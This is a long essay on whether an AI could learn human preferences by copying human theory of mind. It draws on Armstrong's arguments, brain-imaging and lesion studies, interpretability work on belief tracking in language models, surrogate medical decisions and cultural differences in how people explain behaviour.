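Two recent papers are relevant to whether language models project their own tastes onto others, but neither answers the question. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) finds that models associate themselves with good things, and that instructions to be neutral rarely changed this. But favouring oneself is different from assuming that others share one's tastes. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) rebuilds Ross and colleagues' false consensus study for language models. However, its models play human participants, so if those who choose differently also give different estimates of how common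 each choice is, they may be imitating people who project.

A direct test would vary the model's own preferences while keeping its knowledge of people the same. Researchers could train one copy of a model to favour small bets and another to avoid them, then ask both what a new user is likely to want. If their answers differed, the difference would have to come from their own preferences, much as the gym-goers' judgements of the lost hikers depended on whether they had just exercised.

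## Whether theory of mind can be separated from the rest of the mind

That test would require researchers to change a model's preferences without changing its information about people. If the two depend on too many of the same parts of the model, retraining one will disturb the other. Armstrong doubts that a few labelled examples will be enough, mainly because he has a similar worry about the human brain.

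### The pessimistic scenario

In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, a few labelled cases are not enough to separate a person's preferences from her beliefs and biases. Copying the human theory of mind into the machine also fails, because it is entangled with the rest of the brain. To isolate it, someone would have to distinguish the brain activity involved in inferring another person's goals from the activity involved in remembering her, envying her or wishing her well. Making that distinction requires the same human theory of mind that the copying was meant to provide.

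Armstrong expects such a machine to learn categories that fit the labelled cases but differ from human ones elsewhere. People would correct its mistakes and add examples, but this would help only until the machine reached an area that nobody had labelled. A machine trained on shopping and gambling might do well on both, then misread a man who has complained about his job for years and never left it.

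Armstrong argues that even infinite intelligence cannot answer a badly posed question, so a cleverer machine would not necessarily do better. Asking how many hills a county has is a bit like this. A better survey could give the height of every field to the millimetre, but the heights don't determine where one hill ends and the next begins. Walkers can agree on a convention, such as counting only summits that rise thirty metres above the land around them, and a simple program can then do the counting.

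Armstrong also tells a story about Alice, a highly intelligent alien who wants to understand people. Her own species is most sincere in public and under strong emotion, and she assumes that humans are too. The evidence seems to support her. People praise the powerful in public and behave obsequiously towards them, so she concludes that the praise is sincere and that their private mockery is some kind of social ritual. When people calmly explain her mistake in private, she discounts what they say. When they make the same point in emotional public speeches, she notices that the speeches are staged and trusts them even less.

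One reader was surprised by Alice's confidence and would have expected her to be too uncertain to act. Another pointed out that an AI would start with labelled examples, which should show it which kind of speech to trust. This seems right about Alice, because her whole misunderstanding rests on one wrong assumption that a single label could correct. But people would have to know which label she was missing, and in the story they take a long time to find out.

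### When a bias looks like a taste

Armstrong suspects that preferences and biases are hard to separate partly because some biases closely resemble tastes. *Three anchorings* describes three cases in which a single detail changes what someone will pay for chocolate. In the first, she thinks about the last two digits of her social security number beforehand; in the second, the vendor is rude; in the third, the chocolate tastes disgusting. Almost everyone calls the effect of the digits a bias and the effect of the taste a preference, but Armstrong expects people to disagree about the rude vendor.

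*Anchoring vs taste* asks whether looking inside the agent would help. It imagines a simple agent with two parts, a modeller and an assessor. The modeller passes the details that matter to the assessor, which sets a price but also sees the whole scene directly. In one film clip, someone spins a wheel that lands on either £0.01 or £100. In another, the chocolate turns out to contain nuts or not. The agent will pay £3 for the chocolate after the high number or the nuts, and £1 otherwise. The post then adds the normative assumption that anything the modeller doesn't pass on is irrelevant to what the agent wants.

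| | Number on the wheel | Nuts in the chocolate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect on the price, both agents | £1 rises to £3 | £1 rises to £3 |
| Human-like agent | Modeller leaves it out, so a bias | Modeller passes it on, so a preference |
| Other agent | Modeller passes it on, so a preference | Modeller leaves it out, so a bias |

The two agents behave identically, yet the assumption gives each a sensible interpretation. It would work less well for the woman with the lottery ticket. If she gives in on Fridays, she may be thinking only of how much fun the ticket will be. Her modeller passes that on, so the assumption would count her weakness as a preference. The assumption catches influences she doesn't notice, but people usually notice temptation. The example also assumes that an observer can already tell which part is the modeller and what its messages mean.

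*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) shows how quickly the possible interpretations of a person's behaviour multiply. Suppose, with invented prices, that a woman bids £6 for milk chocolate, which the auctioneer calls sweet, and £4 for dark, which he calls sour. She may prefer milk chocolate, or she may prefer dark but the pleasant word adds £2 to one bid and the unpleasant word takes £2 off the other. The words may also change how much she enjoys the chocolate. She also bids £1 more after hearing a high number. This may be anchoring, or she may like naming prices close to numbers she has just heard. The three explanations for the chocolate and two for the number make six combinations, all of which fit the same bids.

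An experimenter might let the bidder choose the number the auctioneer announces. If she enjoys matching the number, she should choose a low one, so that matching it costs her little. If she knows she is prone to anchoring, she should choose the amount she was going to bid anyway. Armstrong replies that this test relies on true but unstated assumptions, such as that people want to keep their money and are fairly good at keeping it.

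Choosing among six combinations takes less than three bits of information, so the number of combinations is not the difficulty. Twenty independent yes-or-no ambiguities would allow over a million combinations, but twenty answers would settle them all. The hope is that a few answers would settle many ambiguities at once, as when a child who learns that one remark is rude can recognise many others. But if preferences and biases are entangled, the machine can learn little about jobs or marriages from an answer about chocolate.

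The variety of biases suggests that an answer for one bias might not carry over well to another. *What are biases anyway* uses "type" as programmers do, to mean the kind of object something is, and finds that "bias" covers many types. Not working out all the consequences of a choice is a shortcut in a calculation. Weakness of will changes how much weight some preferences get. A prejudice is the same type of object as a preference, and people call it a bias because they would rather be rid of it. Even a preference that someone endorses can become a bias if it conflicts with her other preferences and they outweigh it.

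Armstrong adds that the brain reuses its parts. For example, the moral preference for purity reuses some of the emotion of disgust. A man who refuses to eat a foreign dish may dislike the taste, have a moral objection or be prejudiced against the people who cook it. If disgust underlies all three, finding it in his brain wouldn't show which one made him refuse.

### Three levels of access

Armstrong's distinction between black-box, white-box and structured white-box knowledge shows the problem of labels most clearly. In a commenter's example, an observer with black-box access sees only what a robot does, while one with white-box access can read its program, but with every name replaced by a random string. An observer with structured white-box access can read the program with its original names.

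Full access to one level gives full knowledge of that level, so the hard part is inferring the next one. Many programs produce the same behaviour, and a program can contain steps that do nothing. Armstrong thinks a preference for simplicity works very well for choosing among programs, but it doesn't work for restoring the names of a program's parts.

Suppose an observer knows that the program has three parts, which should be called "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". Information flows into the beliefs and the preferences, and from both into the action selector. The observer can swap the first two names, and can also redraw the boundaries so that the beliefs and preferences only pass information along and the action selector does all the processing. This division is much like the indifferent planner, and it is simpler than the sensible one because it doesn't require specifying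 where the real boundaries are.

Armstrong proposes saying more about what the names mean. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, so the part that reacts less to new information is more likely to hold the preferences. Other assumptions could be as specific as "red faces and shouting denotes anger". Such assumptions can easily go wrong, though. The woman may have misjudged the odds for twenty years, while her friend's enthusiasm for the game lasted a month. If we went by speed of change, her mistake would look like a preference and his preference would look like a belief.

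People have black-box access and some structured white-box access to one another. When they see someone freeze on a stage, they use their theory of mind to label the reaction "fear".

### Whether preferences are a part of the mind at all

All this assumes that there is something in the program to label. The commenter with the robot asked what would happen if no variable or function in its program corresponded to preferences. Preferences might instead be a quantity that onlookers calculate from many parts of the program, using a formula that the program does not contain. Similarly, no piece of a chair is its centre of gravity, but anyone who knows the formula can work out where it is.

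Armstrong accepted that preferences are a way of interpreting the robot, and answered that the formula is then a labelled model in the onlookers' heads. A machine might then find nothing in the woman's brain to label as her preferences, and would do better to look for the formula in her friends' brains. But the formula may not match any single part of their brains either.

Another objection is that dividing a program into useful modules makes it shorter, so a machine looking for short descriptions should find preferences by itself. A commenter gave the example of a hockey match in which the teams switch ends at the start of the second period. Someone who has described each team as wanting to get the puck into a particular net only has to change which net, while someone who has described the players' movements without mentioning what they want has to start again.

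Armstrong replied that the division that best shortens a description is probably not the best one for finding preferences. He argued that people find it natural to divide agents this way because they have a theory of mind, and that an AI without one might not. He then conceded that such an AI might, and said the question needed empirical work.

The hockey example makes it likely that a good compressed model of a team would contain something like a variable for the net the team is attacking, but the variable would not come labelled as the team's goal. An observer could still say that the team hates putting the puck in that net and plans to do it anyway. The commenter's argument is better evidence that a machine would have something worth labelling than that it could do without labels.

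It may also be possible to use the interpreter without finding it. A reader argued that someone who can copy a brain can learn anything its owner knows. They could show the copy a woman buying her ticket and ask whether she is making a mistake. The copy would answer as its owner would, with the same projections and reasons to lie, so asking it is much like asking a friend. This would produce labels, perhaps with very little effort, but it would not separate the interpreter from the rest of the mind.

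### What scans and injuries can separate

Neuroscientists have been quite successful at locating theory of mind, which means finding where brain activity or damage correlates with it. Isolating an ability is harder, because researchers must find a part that can do the job by itself or that they can alter without affecting much else.

Around 2000, laboratories began scanning people's brains while they thought about other people's thoughts. The laboratories used different tasks and scanners in different countries, but they all found basically the same group of regions, which Saxe (2024) considers remarkable. These regions include the temporo-parietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, on both sides of the brain.

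A common test compares two kinds of story. In one, a character has a false belief, as Sally does about her ball. In the other, someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the reader has to say what the photograph shows. Both involve an out-of-date record of the world, but only the first involves a mind. Averaged across 63 people, the belief stories produced more activity in these regions (Koster-Hale and Saxe, 2018).

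Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, tested whether the temporo-parietal junction simply responds to people. It responded more to stories about what someone thought than to stories about someone's physical appearance. The stories about appearance produced no more activity than stories about objects. So the region seems to respond to people's thoughts in particular.

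It is not fully clear whether the brain network involved in theory of mind is specific to thinking about minds, which Saxe (2018) treats as a critical question in *Theory of mind neural basis*. The right temporo-parietal junction, part of this network, also becomes active when something unexpected draws a person's attention. One study placed the two functions in exactly the same spot, but Triantafyllou, Brown and colleagues found two neighbouring regions in *Distinct regions of right temporo-parietal junction are selective for theory of mind*. Scanners measure changes in blood oxygen over areas containing a great many neurons, so even a perfect overlap would not show that the same neurons do both jobs.

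The review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* describes a 2014 meta-analysis in which Matthias Schurz and colleagues combined studies of six kinds of task, from false-belief stories to strategic games. They also found a common core of brain regions, with the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporo-parietal junction active in all six. Each kind of task also involved other regions, such as the thalamus for games and the precuneus for judging someone's traits. In another study in the review, a program used only the pattern of brain activity to distinguish thinking about thoughts from thinking about feelings, with 85 percent accuracy.

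Schurz and colleagues published a larger meta-analysis of 188 studies of theory of mind and empathy in 2021. They sorted the tasks into three groups, which were mainly cognitive, mainly emotional, or a combination of the two. This suggests that theory of mind is a family of abilities that people combine differently for different tasks. A machine that needed the interpreter would have to find the particular combination that separates preferences from mistakes, which researchers didn't look for in these studies.

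The review suggests using brain data as a source of normative assumptions, by studying the priors and biases in regions like these. But researchers would still have to decide which patterns were part of the interpreter and which were the judge's own errors.

Projection is another reason to expect theory of mind to be hard to separate from the rest of the mind. In 2006, Jason Mitchell and colleagues had people read about two strangers, one liberal and one conservative, then predict the strangers' opinions and give their own. A lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex was active both when people judged themselves and when they judged the stranger they identified with. A higher area responded more to the other stranger. Brain activity tends to fall when a process repeats, and in 2008 Adrianna Jenkins and colleagues used this to test whether the overlap reflected a shared process. When people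 judged themselves, activity in the lower area was weaker if they had just judged someone similar than if they had just judged someone dissimilar.

A 2012 meta-analysis of 107 studies by Bryan Denny and colleagues found the same general arrangement, with judgements of oneself associated with activity lower in this area and judgements of others with activity higher up. These findings fit the idea that people first decide whether someone is like them and, if so, simulate that person. They also suggest that the interpreter would be hard to separate from the rest of the mind. If people judge a similar person by running their own preferences, a copy of the interpreter without those preferences would lack something it needs. But the overlap is partial and weakens as the other person becomes less similar, so some of the processes people use to judge those unlike themselves may be separable.

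Brain injuries give stronger evidence than scans because they show what an ability depends on. In *Seeing it my way* (2005), Samson, Apperly and colleagues studied WBA, a man whose brain damage included his right frontal lobe. They gave him two kinds of false-belief task. In the harder kind, he knew where an object was and had to say where someone with a false belief would look for it. In the easier kind, he didn't know where the object was, so he had no belief of his own to suppress. A woman saw which of two boxes held the object and left the room, and a man then swapped the boxes. When she came back, she pointed to the box she thought held the object, and WBA had to work out from her mistake where it really was.

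WBA did well on the easier task and very badly on the harder one, so he could work out what another person believed as long as he had no conflicting belief himself. He also made egocentric errors about other people's emotions, desires and visual experiences. Samson and colleagues had described three patients the year before with damage to the left temporo-parietal junction, who had trouble working out other people's beliefs even when they had no belief of their own to suppress.

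Samson, Apperly and Humphreys (2007), in *Error analyses reveal contrasting deficits in "theory of mind"*, compared the two kinds of patient on a task with three possible answers. The patient who could not suppress his own view almost always gave the answer that matched it. The other patient tended to avoid his own view but relied on misleading clues to the other person's. So inferring another person's view and suppressing one's own seem to be separate abilities, which would match the simulating and adjusting steps of the procedure reasonably well.

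WBA also had trouble with general tests of mental control, so his errors might come from a broader difficulty in ignoring distractions. In *Self-perspective inhibition deficits cannot be explained by general executive control difficulties*, Samson, Houthuys and Humphreys tested this with two pairs of patients who all had prefrontal damage and did badly on such tests. This time the patients had to judge other people's desires. The researchers concluded that general difficulties with control could not explain why some of the patients had trouble setting their own desires aside.

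In 2010, Liane Young and colleagues used magnetic stimulation to briefly disrupt the right temporo-parietal junction in healthy people while they made moral judgements. Participants judged failed attempts to harm someone more leniently, which suggests that they gave less weight to intent. They still condemned actual harm. This is about as close as the brain research comes to isolating part of the interpreter, since stimulation seemed to change how people weighed intent and left their moral judgement otherwise working. But the effect was small, and none of these patients or volunteers had to decide whether a choice went against the chooser's own wishes.

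### Reading and breaking language models

Researchers have far better access to a language model than to a brain. They can record every number in it, change any of them and run it again. They have used this access to look for theory of mind.

In 2024, Wentao Zhu and colleagues gave two language models stories in which a character either notices a change or misses it. In one story, a barista fills a jug with oat milk and a colleague swaps the oat milk for almond milk. They trained linear classifiers on the models' internal activity, and these could tell whether a belief was true from the character's point of view and from that of an all-knowing reader. The researchers used the reader's view to stand in for the model's own. When they shifted the activity along the directions the classifiers had found, the models' answers to theory-of-mind questions changed.

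That last step matters because a classifier can find information in a model that the model never uses. The researchers knew what each character believed, so they could use those beliefs as labels to identify a direction in the model's internal numbers as "belief". For beliefs in simple stories, the labels let them turn white-box access into a small piece of structured knowledge. Armstrong has suggested informally that if preferences, theory of mind or any of the related elements is easy to deduce, the others will be too. If so, the result is encouraging, though beliefs in such stories are much easier to label than mistakes.

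A 2025 study by Yuheng Wu and colleagues shows that locating the parameters theory of mind depends on doesn't necessarily isolate it from other abilities. They looked for the parameters to which theory-of-mind performance was most sensitive, and found that altering as little as 0.001 percent of a model's parameters made that performance significantly worse. The same changes also damaged the models' ability to find things in a text and to understand language in general. Wu and colleagues traced much of the effect to the way the models keep track of word order. A model that loses track of who did what before whom will do badly on most tasks, including the question about Sally's ball.

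The result doesn't prove that theory of mind is entangled with language throughout the model, because a search for the parameters that do the most damage when changed will tend to find parts that everything depends on. To find a separate component for theory of mind, if there is one, researchers would have to look for changes that harm judgements about minds but leave other abilities intact.

Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2025) traced the whole mechanism that Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model, uses to track characters' beliefs in one kind of story. Two characters each change an object, and may or may not see what the other does. The model gives each character, object and state a kind of index number and stores these together. When asked what a character believes, it uses these numbers to look up the right state. If the story states that one character can see the other, the model creates another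 marker and uses it to look up what the observer has learned.

A model could use lookup by index to track many things besides minds, such as which parcel is in which van. Only the marker for who can see whom seems particular to beliefs. If the rest of a model's theory of mind is similar, it consists of general machinery plus a few special additions, and it is unclear whether those additions make sense without the machinery. Some interventions seem fairly selective, such as the training for self-other overlap by Carauleanu and colleagues. But that training changed how the models treated Bob, and nobody extracted a working interpreter from them.

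### An experiment to tell the scenarios apart

A better test would use the judgement that matters, which is why someone made a choice, and measure how well labels from one area of life carry over to others. Researchers could write several thousand short cases across eight areas, such as food, gambling, work and friendship. In each case, someone makes a choice, and a panel judges whether it mainly reflects a preference, a false belief or a bias. Many cases should come in pairs where the behaviour is the same and only the reason differs, as with the price of the chocolate after the wheel and after the nuts.

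The researchers would then train a simple classifier on the internal activity of a language model as it reads the cases, using 10, then 100, then 1,000 labels from six of the areas, and test it each time on the other two. If members of the panel agree with one another 85 percent of the time, then in the optimistic scenario, accuracy in the two new areas should rise to nearly 85 percent after a modest number of labels. In the pessimistic scenario, the classifier should do well in the original six areas and badly in the new ones, however many labels it gets.

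Success might only mean that the classifier had picked up words like "regret" and "tempted", so the cases would have to avoid them. As a further check, the researchers could train the classifier on a second set of labels that follow a consistent but non-human rule, such as the one that fits the other agent in the chocolate example, where the number on the wheel counts as a preference and the nuts as a bias. If the classifier learned this rule as easily as the human one and applied it just as well in new areas, then the model would contain no particular division between preferences and biases for a few labels to find, and the classifier would have learned the human division entirely from the labels.

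A good classifier would show only that the researchers had located the distinction in the model's activity. To find out whether they had isolated it from the model's other abilities, they could remove the activity that the classifier relies on and test the model again. If the distinction is isolated, the model should get much worse at judging mistakes, while its grasp of language, memory for the story and predictions of what people do next should stay about the same. The researchers could also test the model's own choices between gambles. If these changed along with its judgements of other people, that would suggest it had been using its own preferences to judge theirs.

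Positive results in language models might not hold for people, because the models learned from human writing and may store the distinction more neatly than brains do. To test people, researchers could use magnetic stimulation. Volunteers would judge whether other people's purchases were mistakes and make the same purchases themselves, with and without stimulation. If stimulation changed their judgements but not their own purchases, at least part of the human interpreter would be separable. If it changed neither, the researchers would have learned little, because they might have stimulated the wrong place.

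## Whether human judgements of goals hold for unfamiliar people and situations

If researchers isolated the interpreter and ran it in a machine, the machine would judge people about as well as people do, with similar errors. People agree that a man who is red in the face, shouting and throwing punches is angry, but agreement in such easy cases does not show how accurately they judge harder cases, or people unlike anyone they know.

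### Imagining and asking

For *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) ran 25 experiments and found no consistent sign that telling people to take another person's perspective makes their judgements of that person more accurate. About two thirds of the 336 people to whom they described such tests had predicted that it would.

In the first fifteen experiments, people judged strangers by naming emotions from faces, postures or photographs of eyes, or by trying to spot fake smiles and lies. Those told to imagine being the other person took longer and did slightly worse overall, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The drop was statistically significant in only a few of the experiments, and in one of them accuracy rose. Nine more experiments asked romantic partners, or strangers who had just met, to predict each other's opinions and tastes in things like films and jokes.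 Again the instruction didn't help.

Perspective taking did reduce egocentric errors in the story about Vicki's violin, which some of the participants also read. So people can project less without becoming more accurate. Setting aside one's own view helps only if one has a better basis for judging the other person's. Eyal and colleagues note that the married couples in Hoch's study would have done better to project their own views completely.

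The last experiment compared imagining another person's views with asking about them. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 statements, such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits", on a seven-point scale.

| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they got right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing in particular | 4.9 | 12.6 |
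| Wrote for five minutes about a day in the partner's life, as if living it | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked the partner about the even-numbered statements | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked the partner about the odd-numbered statements | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked the partner about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

People who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. This was expected, because the statements came from a set designed so that knowing the answer to one is little help in predicting the answer to another. Surprisingly, people who had asked were not significantly more confident in their predictions than people who had only imagined.

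People with no instructions probably imagine the other person's view to some extent anyway, so these experiments show only that trying harder adds nothing, not that imagining is useless. They also measured accuracy against the partner's own answer, so they didn't test whether a husband can tell when his wife is mistaken about what is good for her, which is the judgement that friends of the woman with the lottery ticket have to make about her. Still, if the results carry over to a machine, it would gain more from asking people questions than from better imitating how they imagine each other's views.

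### Choosing for a patient who cannot speak

When a patient is unconscious and can't be asked, doctors often turn to a relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of people, of how well relatives and other chosen representatives do this. The patients in these studies said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in imagined situations, such as a stroke that left them in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. The representatives separately predicted the patients' answers (*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*).

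The representatives were right 68 percent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them, or when the two had discussed treatment before. Discussion did help in the experiment on couples, but those couples had discussed the statements they were about to predict, and they learned nothing about the others. A family's conversation about illness may likewise leave out the situation that later arises.

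*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that patients' representatives do no better than chance. Whether relatives' average accuracy of 68 percent beats chance depends on how often patients refuse the treatment. If half refuse it, guessing is right 50 percent of the time, so relatives do better. But if 70 percent refuse it, someone who always guesses "refuse" does better than the average relative without knowing anything about the patient.

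Some of the errors probably come from projection. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make such decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants predicted that their partner would decide much as they would. This needn't be a mistake, since partners may well agree. But *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people who believed they should follow their partner's wishes still could not entirely set aside their own. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, suggest that a correct prediction may come from a background the two people share rather than from knowledge of the particular patient. If so,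 relatives would predict worst when the patient's wishes are unusual for the family.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical "patient preference predictor" as an alternative. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes surveying many people about their treatment preferences, then using characteristics such as age, education and religion to predict what an unconscious patient would prefer. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first version built with machine learning, using data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. According to TUM's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*, the program predicted participants' preferences about treatment after a cardiac arrest as well as their relatives did, or better.

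This result covers one kind of decision in one country, and the answers were hypothetical. It is still instructive because such a program needs no theory of mind. The program learns from thousands of people's stated wishes which answers tend to go with which characteristics, so it is hard to extend to a choice that no survey has covered.

Others want to personalise the predictions by training a language model on what the patient has written. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that often no option is medically superior, so the choice depends on how the particular patient would weigh the risks and benefits. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the patient's writings contain relevant evidence, people can read it for themselves, and that without such evidence the model will produce something plausible that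 at best reflects people in general.

The objection leaves out an intermediate case, in which the evidence is scattered over thousands of messages and none of them mentions a ventilator. A model might combine this evidence better than a tired relative could. But the family would have trouble telling such a prediction from a plausible invention, so Marchegiani's worry remains serious. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* adds that old records may not reflect later changes in a patient's values, and that a prediction must not replace the patient's own account while she can still give one.

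### Judges from different cultures

Relatives at least tend to share a culture with the patient. In Joan Miller's 1984 study, American adults explained people's actions more by their character, and Indian adults more by the circumstances. Young children in the two countries gave similar explanations, and the difference appeared as they grew up, so people presumably learn it.

Later tests found similar contrasts elsewhere. In 1994, Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng compared American and Chinese newspaper reports of the same murders, and found that the American reports focused more on the killer's character and the Chinese ones more on his situation. American and Chinese students differed in a similar way when they explained the movements of cartoon fish. In 1998, Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett studied how people judge an essay writer who had no choice about which side to argue. Koreans and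 Americans both tended to assume that he meant what he wrote. When the judges first had to write such an essay themselves, the Koreans made this assumption less, while the Americans hardly changed. So people may also differ in how much they learn from being in someone else's position.

These are average differences in how people explain actions, which is not quite the same as how they judge what others want. An American and an Indian friend might agree that the woman with the lottery ticket wants to save. But the American might call her impulsive, which makes the purchase look like a bias, while the Indian might ask whether her colleagues all buy tickets together on Fridays, which makes it look like a reasonable way to join in with them. A machine trained on labels from one country would reproduce the way people there tend to explain behaviour.

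Cultures also change over time. Armstrong considers the aliens of *Star Trek* more familiar to a modern viewer than the people of seventh-century China, because the aliens are modern people with a few traits exaggerated. The Chinese of that period would have thought about society, rank and good behaviour in ways that would seem strange today.

### Too much mind and too little

People see motives in the weather or the stock market, and they can also fail to see ordinary motives in each other. For example, Armstrong says people tend to imagine a rival group as united and often openly evil. He considers this a factual mistake, in addition to any lack of sympathy.

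A commenter suggested that both errors are partly a choice. A torturer finds it painful to imagine what his victim feels, so he learns to stop imagining it, while a child enjoys imagining a teddy bear's feelings and carries on. If this is right, people's own comfort affects which minds they consider, and labels from people during a quarrel would be poor training data for an AI.

Armstrong's point is that a weaker tendency to see motives would lead to fewer imagined motives but more missed ones. This holds if nothing else changes, but knowledge can reduce both errors at once. Someone who learns how share prices form may stop thinking that the market is nervous and still be just as good at noticing when his broker is nervous. A machine that copied human theory of mind could have such knowledge too, provided somebody had told it where human judgements of motive go wrong.

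Because of these errors, Armstrong thinks theory of mind is a product of human evolution, not something any intelligent being would work out. He expects that people and an alien species would misjudge each other's motives, however much information they had.

### How Alice stays wrong

Alice, the alien who trusts emotional public speech over calm private talk, can explain away more than people's attempts to correct her. When some people write calmly that strong emotions are the authentic ones, she concludes that people sometimes reveal the truth even when they follow convention. When emotional public statements contradict each other, she says that human preferences are complex and that, by her theories, the contradictions in private talk are a bigger problem. She also calmly agrees with anyone who corrects her in private, because she thinks this is just good manners, so people may take a long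 time to notice that she hasn't changed her mind.

She is even right that the speeches people stage for her are no more sincere than the private explanations behind them. But she wrongly thinks people didn't mean the explanations, so this correct belief leads her to misjudge the speeches too.

The explanations would also be partly wrong, since people understand their own theory of mind poorly and may notice parts of it only when they meet a mind that lacks them. Armstrong sees this as one reason anthropologists live with the people they study instead of only asking them questions. Alice also might not discover her mistake through bad predictions, since Armstrong thinks she might predict human behaviour better than people do.

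He separates two claims that the story might support. The stronger claim is that Alice could never learn human theory of mind, even with unlimited time and perfect rationality. The weaker claim is that she could not learn it in a reasonable time. The story can't prove either, but it makes the weaker claim easier to believe, because each of Alice's replies is sensible given what she already believes.

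### What might correct her

One of Armstrong's readers suggested that Alice should compare what people say with facts they have a reason to lie about. Suppose the woman with the lottery ticket loudly insists at a party that she never gambles, and later admits privately that she spends two dollars a week on it. The shop's records show which statement was true. After a few hundred such cases, Alice would know that private statements are more accurate than public ones.

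Armstrong answered that the experimental psychologists who design such tests already start with a human theory of mind. They need it to guess what people will lie about. Alice could do without it by checking every statement for which records exist. But no shop keeps a record of what the woman wants, so Alice would have to assume that people who are honest in private about their spending are also honest in private about their wishes. This assumption seems modest, but she couldn't derive it from the records.

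Another reader would rather trade with aliens than talk to them, to see what they spend scarce resources on. Armstrong objected that Alice would then conclude that people don't want to be rich, because they ignore many chances to profit that she can see. The reader replied that he believes ants like sugar, yet doesn't expect every ant within ten miles to set off when he spills some. Alice could point out an opportunity and see whether people take it. Armstrong agreed that she has to distinguish people who don't know about an opportunity from those who don't care and those who can't plan that far ahead, but he doubted that she could, because each distinction needs a further assumption.

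The reader who expected labelled examples to keep an AI out of her trouble thought the real danger was a system that fits a fixed template, such as noisy rationality, to people as best it can and then pursues whatever goals result. He would look for a better template or avoid relying on a template alone. Either remedy would help, but both require people to supply a normative assumption, which Armstrong says is unavoidable. The disagreement is therefore about how many assumptions are needed, and Armstrong doesn't know whether a few simple ones would be enough.

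One reader disputed the premise because, in his experience, people say things in distress that they don't mean, but they also use excitement to say what they would otherwise hold back. If he is right, Alice understands some people better than Armstrong does, and the label "trust calm private statements" would be wrong for them. The people correcting her would first have to agree on the correction.

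### Judgements inside a clickbait detector

The programmers in Armstrong's clickbait example are in a similar position, because they use their own sense of what readers regret to decide which headlines count as clickbait. He expects a detector trained on their labels to do badly on new kinds of material. The programmers' judgement works in ordinary situations, and the detector has only the examples they happened to label.

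When asked how he knew this, Armstrong pointed to chess. Chess masters did not find it easy to write chess programs, and the programs people did write could not play other games. His critic thought a fairer comparison would be a program that learns to give teaching games of Go by watching a master play against students. Armstrong wondered how such a program would handle something it had never seen. For example, masters don't set simple traps for each other because the traps would never work. A program that had only watched masters play each other might fall into one. The two agreed that an experiment would be worthwhile.

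Armstrong's prediction covers two failures. In the first, the programmers would still judge a new case well, but the detector hasn't learned to match their judgement. It might flag "You won't believe what happened next" as clickbait but miss a sober headline on an empty article. More labels would fix this. In the second, the programmers' own judgement is unreliable. Suppose a site writes a different headline for each reader, based on what has made her click before. The programmers can't easily imagine whether she would regret the click, because the headline would not tempt them. More labels from the programmers would only train the detector to repeat their mistakes, so it would be better to ask her.

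### Limits on predicting an agent somewhere new

Even an observer with perfect judgement can fail in new situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an ideal observer could predict about an AI system's behaviour in a new environment after watching it in a familiar one. The task is easier than any Armstrong considers, because the observer knows the system's goals, the system always chooses the action it predicts will best achieve them, and its predictions about the effects of its decisions are correct in the familiar environment. But the observer doesn't know the system's causal model, meaning its picture of why its decisions have those effects.

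In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. The AI then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two causal models fit everything the observer has seen. Working out the chance of a good outcome under each gives these figures:

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
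| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI would choose treatment 1 for the new patients with the first model and treatment 0 with the second. The observer can't tell which model the AI has, so he can't predict its choice.

He can still set limits. Write z for the blood pressure that the second drug produces. For the new patients, the advantage that the AI sees in treatment 1 is at least

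P(z and good outcome, under treatment 1) + P(z and bad outcome, under treatment 0) − 1

where both probabilities come from the familiar patients. Here this is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The same calculation for treatment 0 gives −0.8, so the advantage of treatment 1 lies somewhere between −0.4 and 0.8. Without any observations it could have been anywhere from −1 to 1. The observer has learned something, but not enough to rule out either treatment.

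He would do better if the new patients resembled the familiar ones. Suppose 90 percent of the familiar patients already had that blood pressure, and 80 percent of those did well on treatment 1 but only 20 percent on treatment 0. The limit would then be 0.72 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.44, and he could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. Watching the AI in several environments also narrows the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, and not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision.

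Their theorems are about AI systems and don't transfer directly to people, who aren't perfect maximisers. An observer of people starts out knowing less, since he has to infer their wants and biases as well as their beliefs about causes. But he can ask them what they think causes what, and he probably shares many of those beliefs. These shared beliefs may be much of why friends can predict each other in new situations.

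### When there is no settled preference to find

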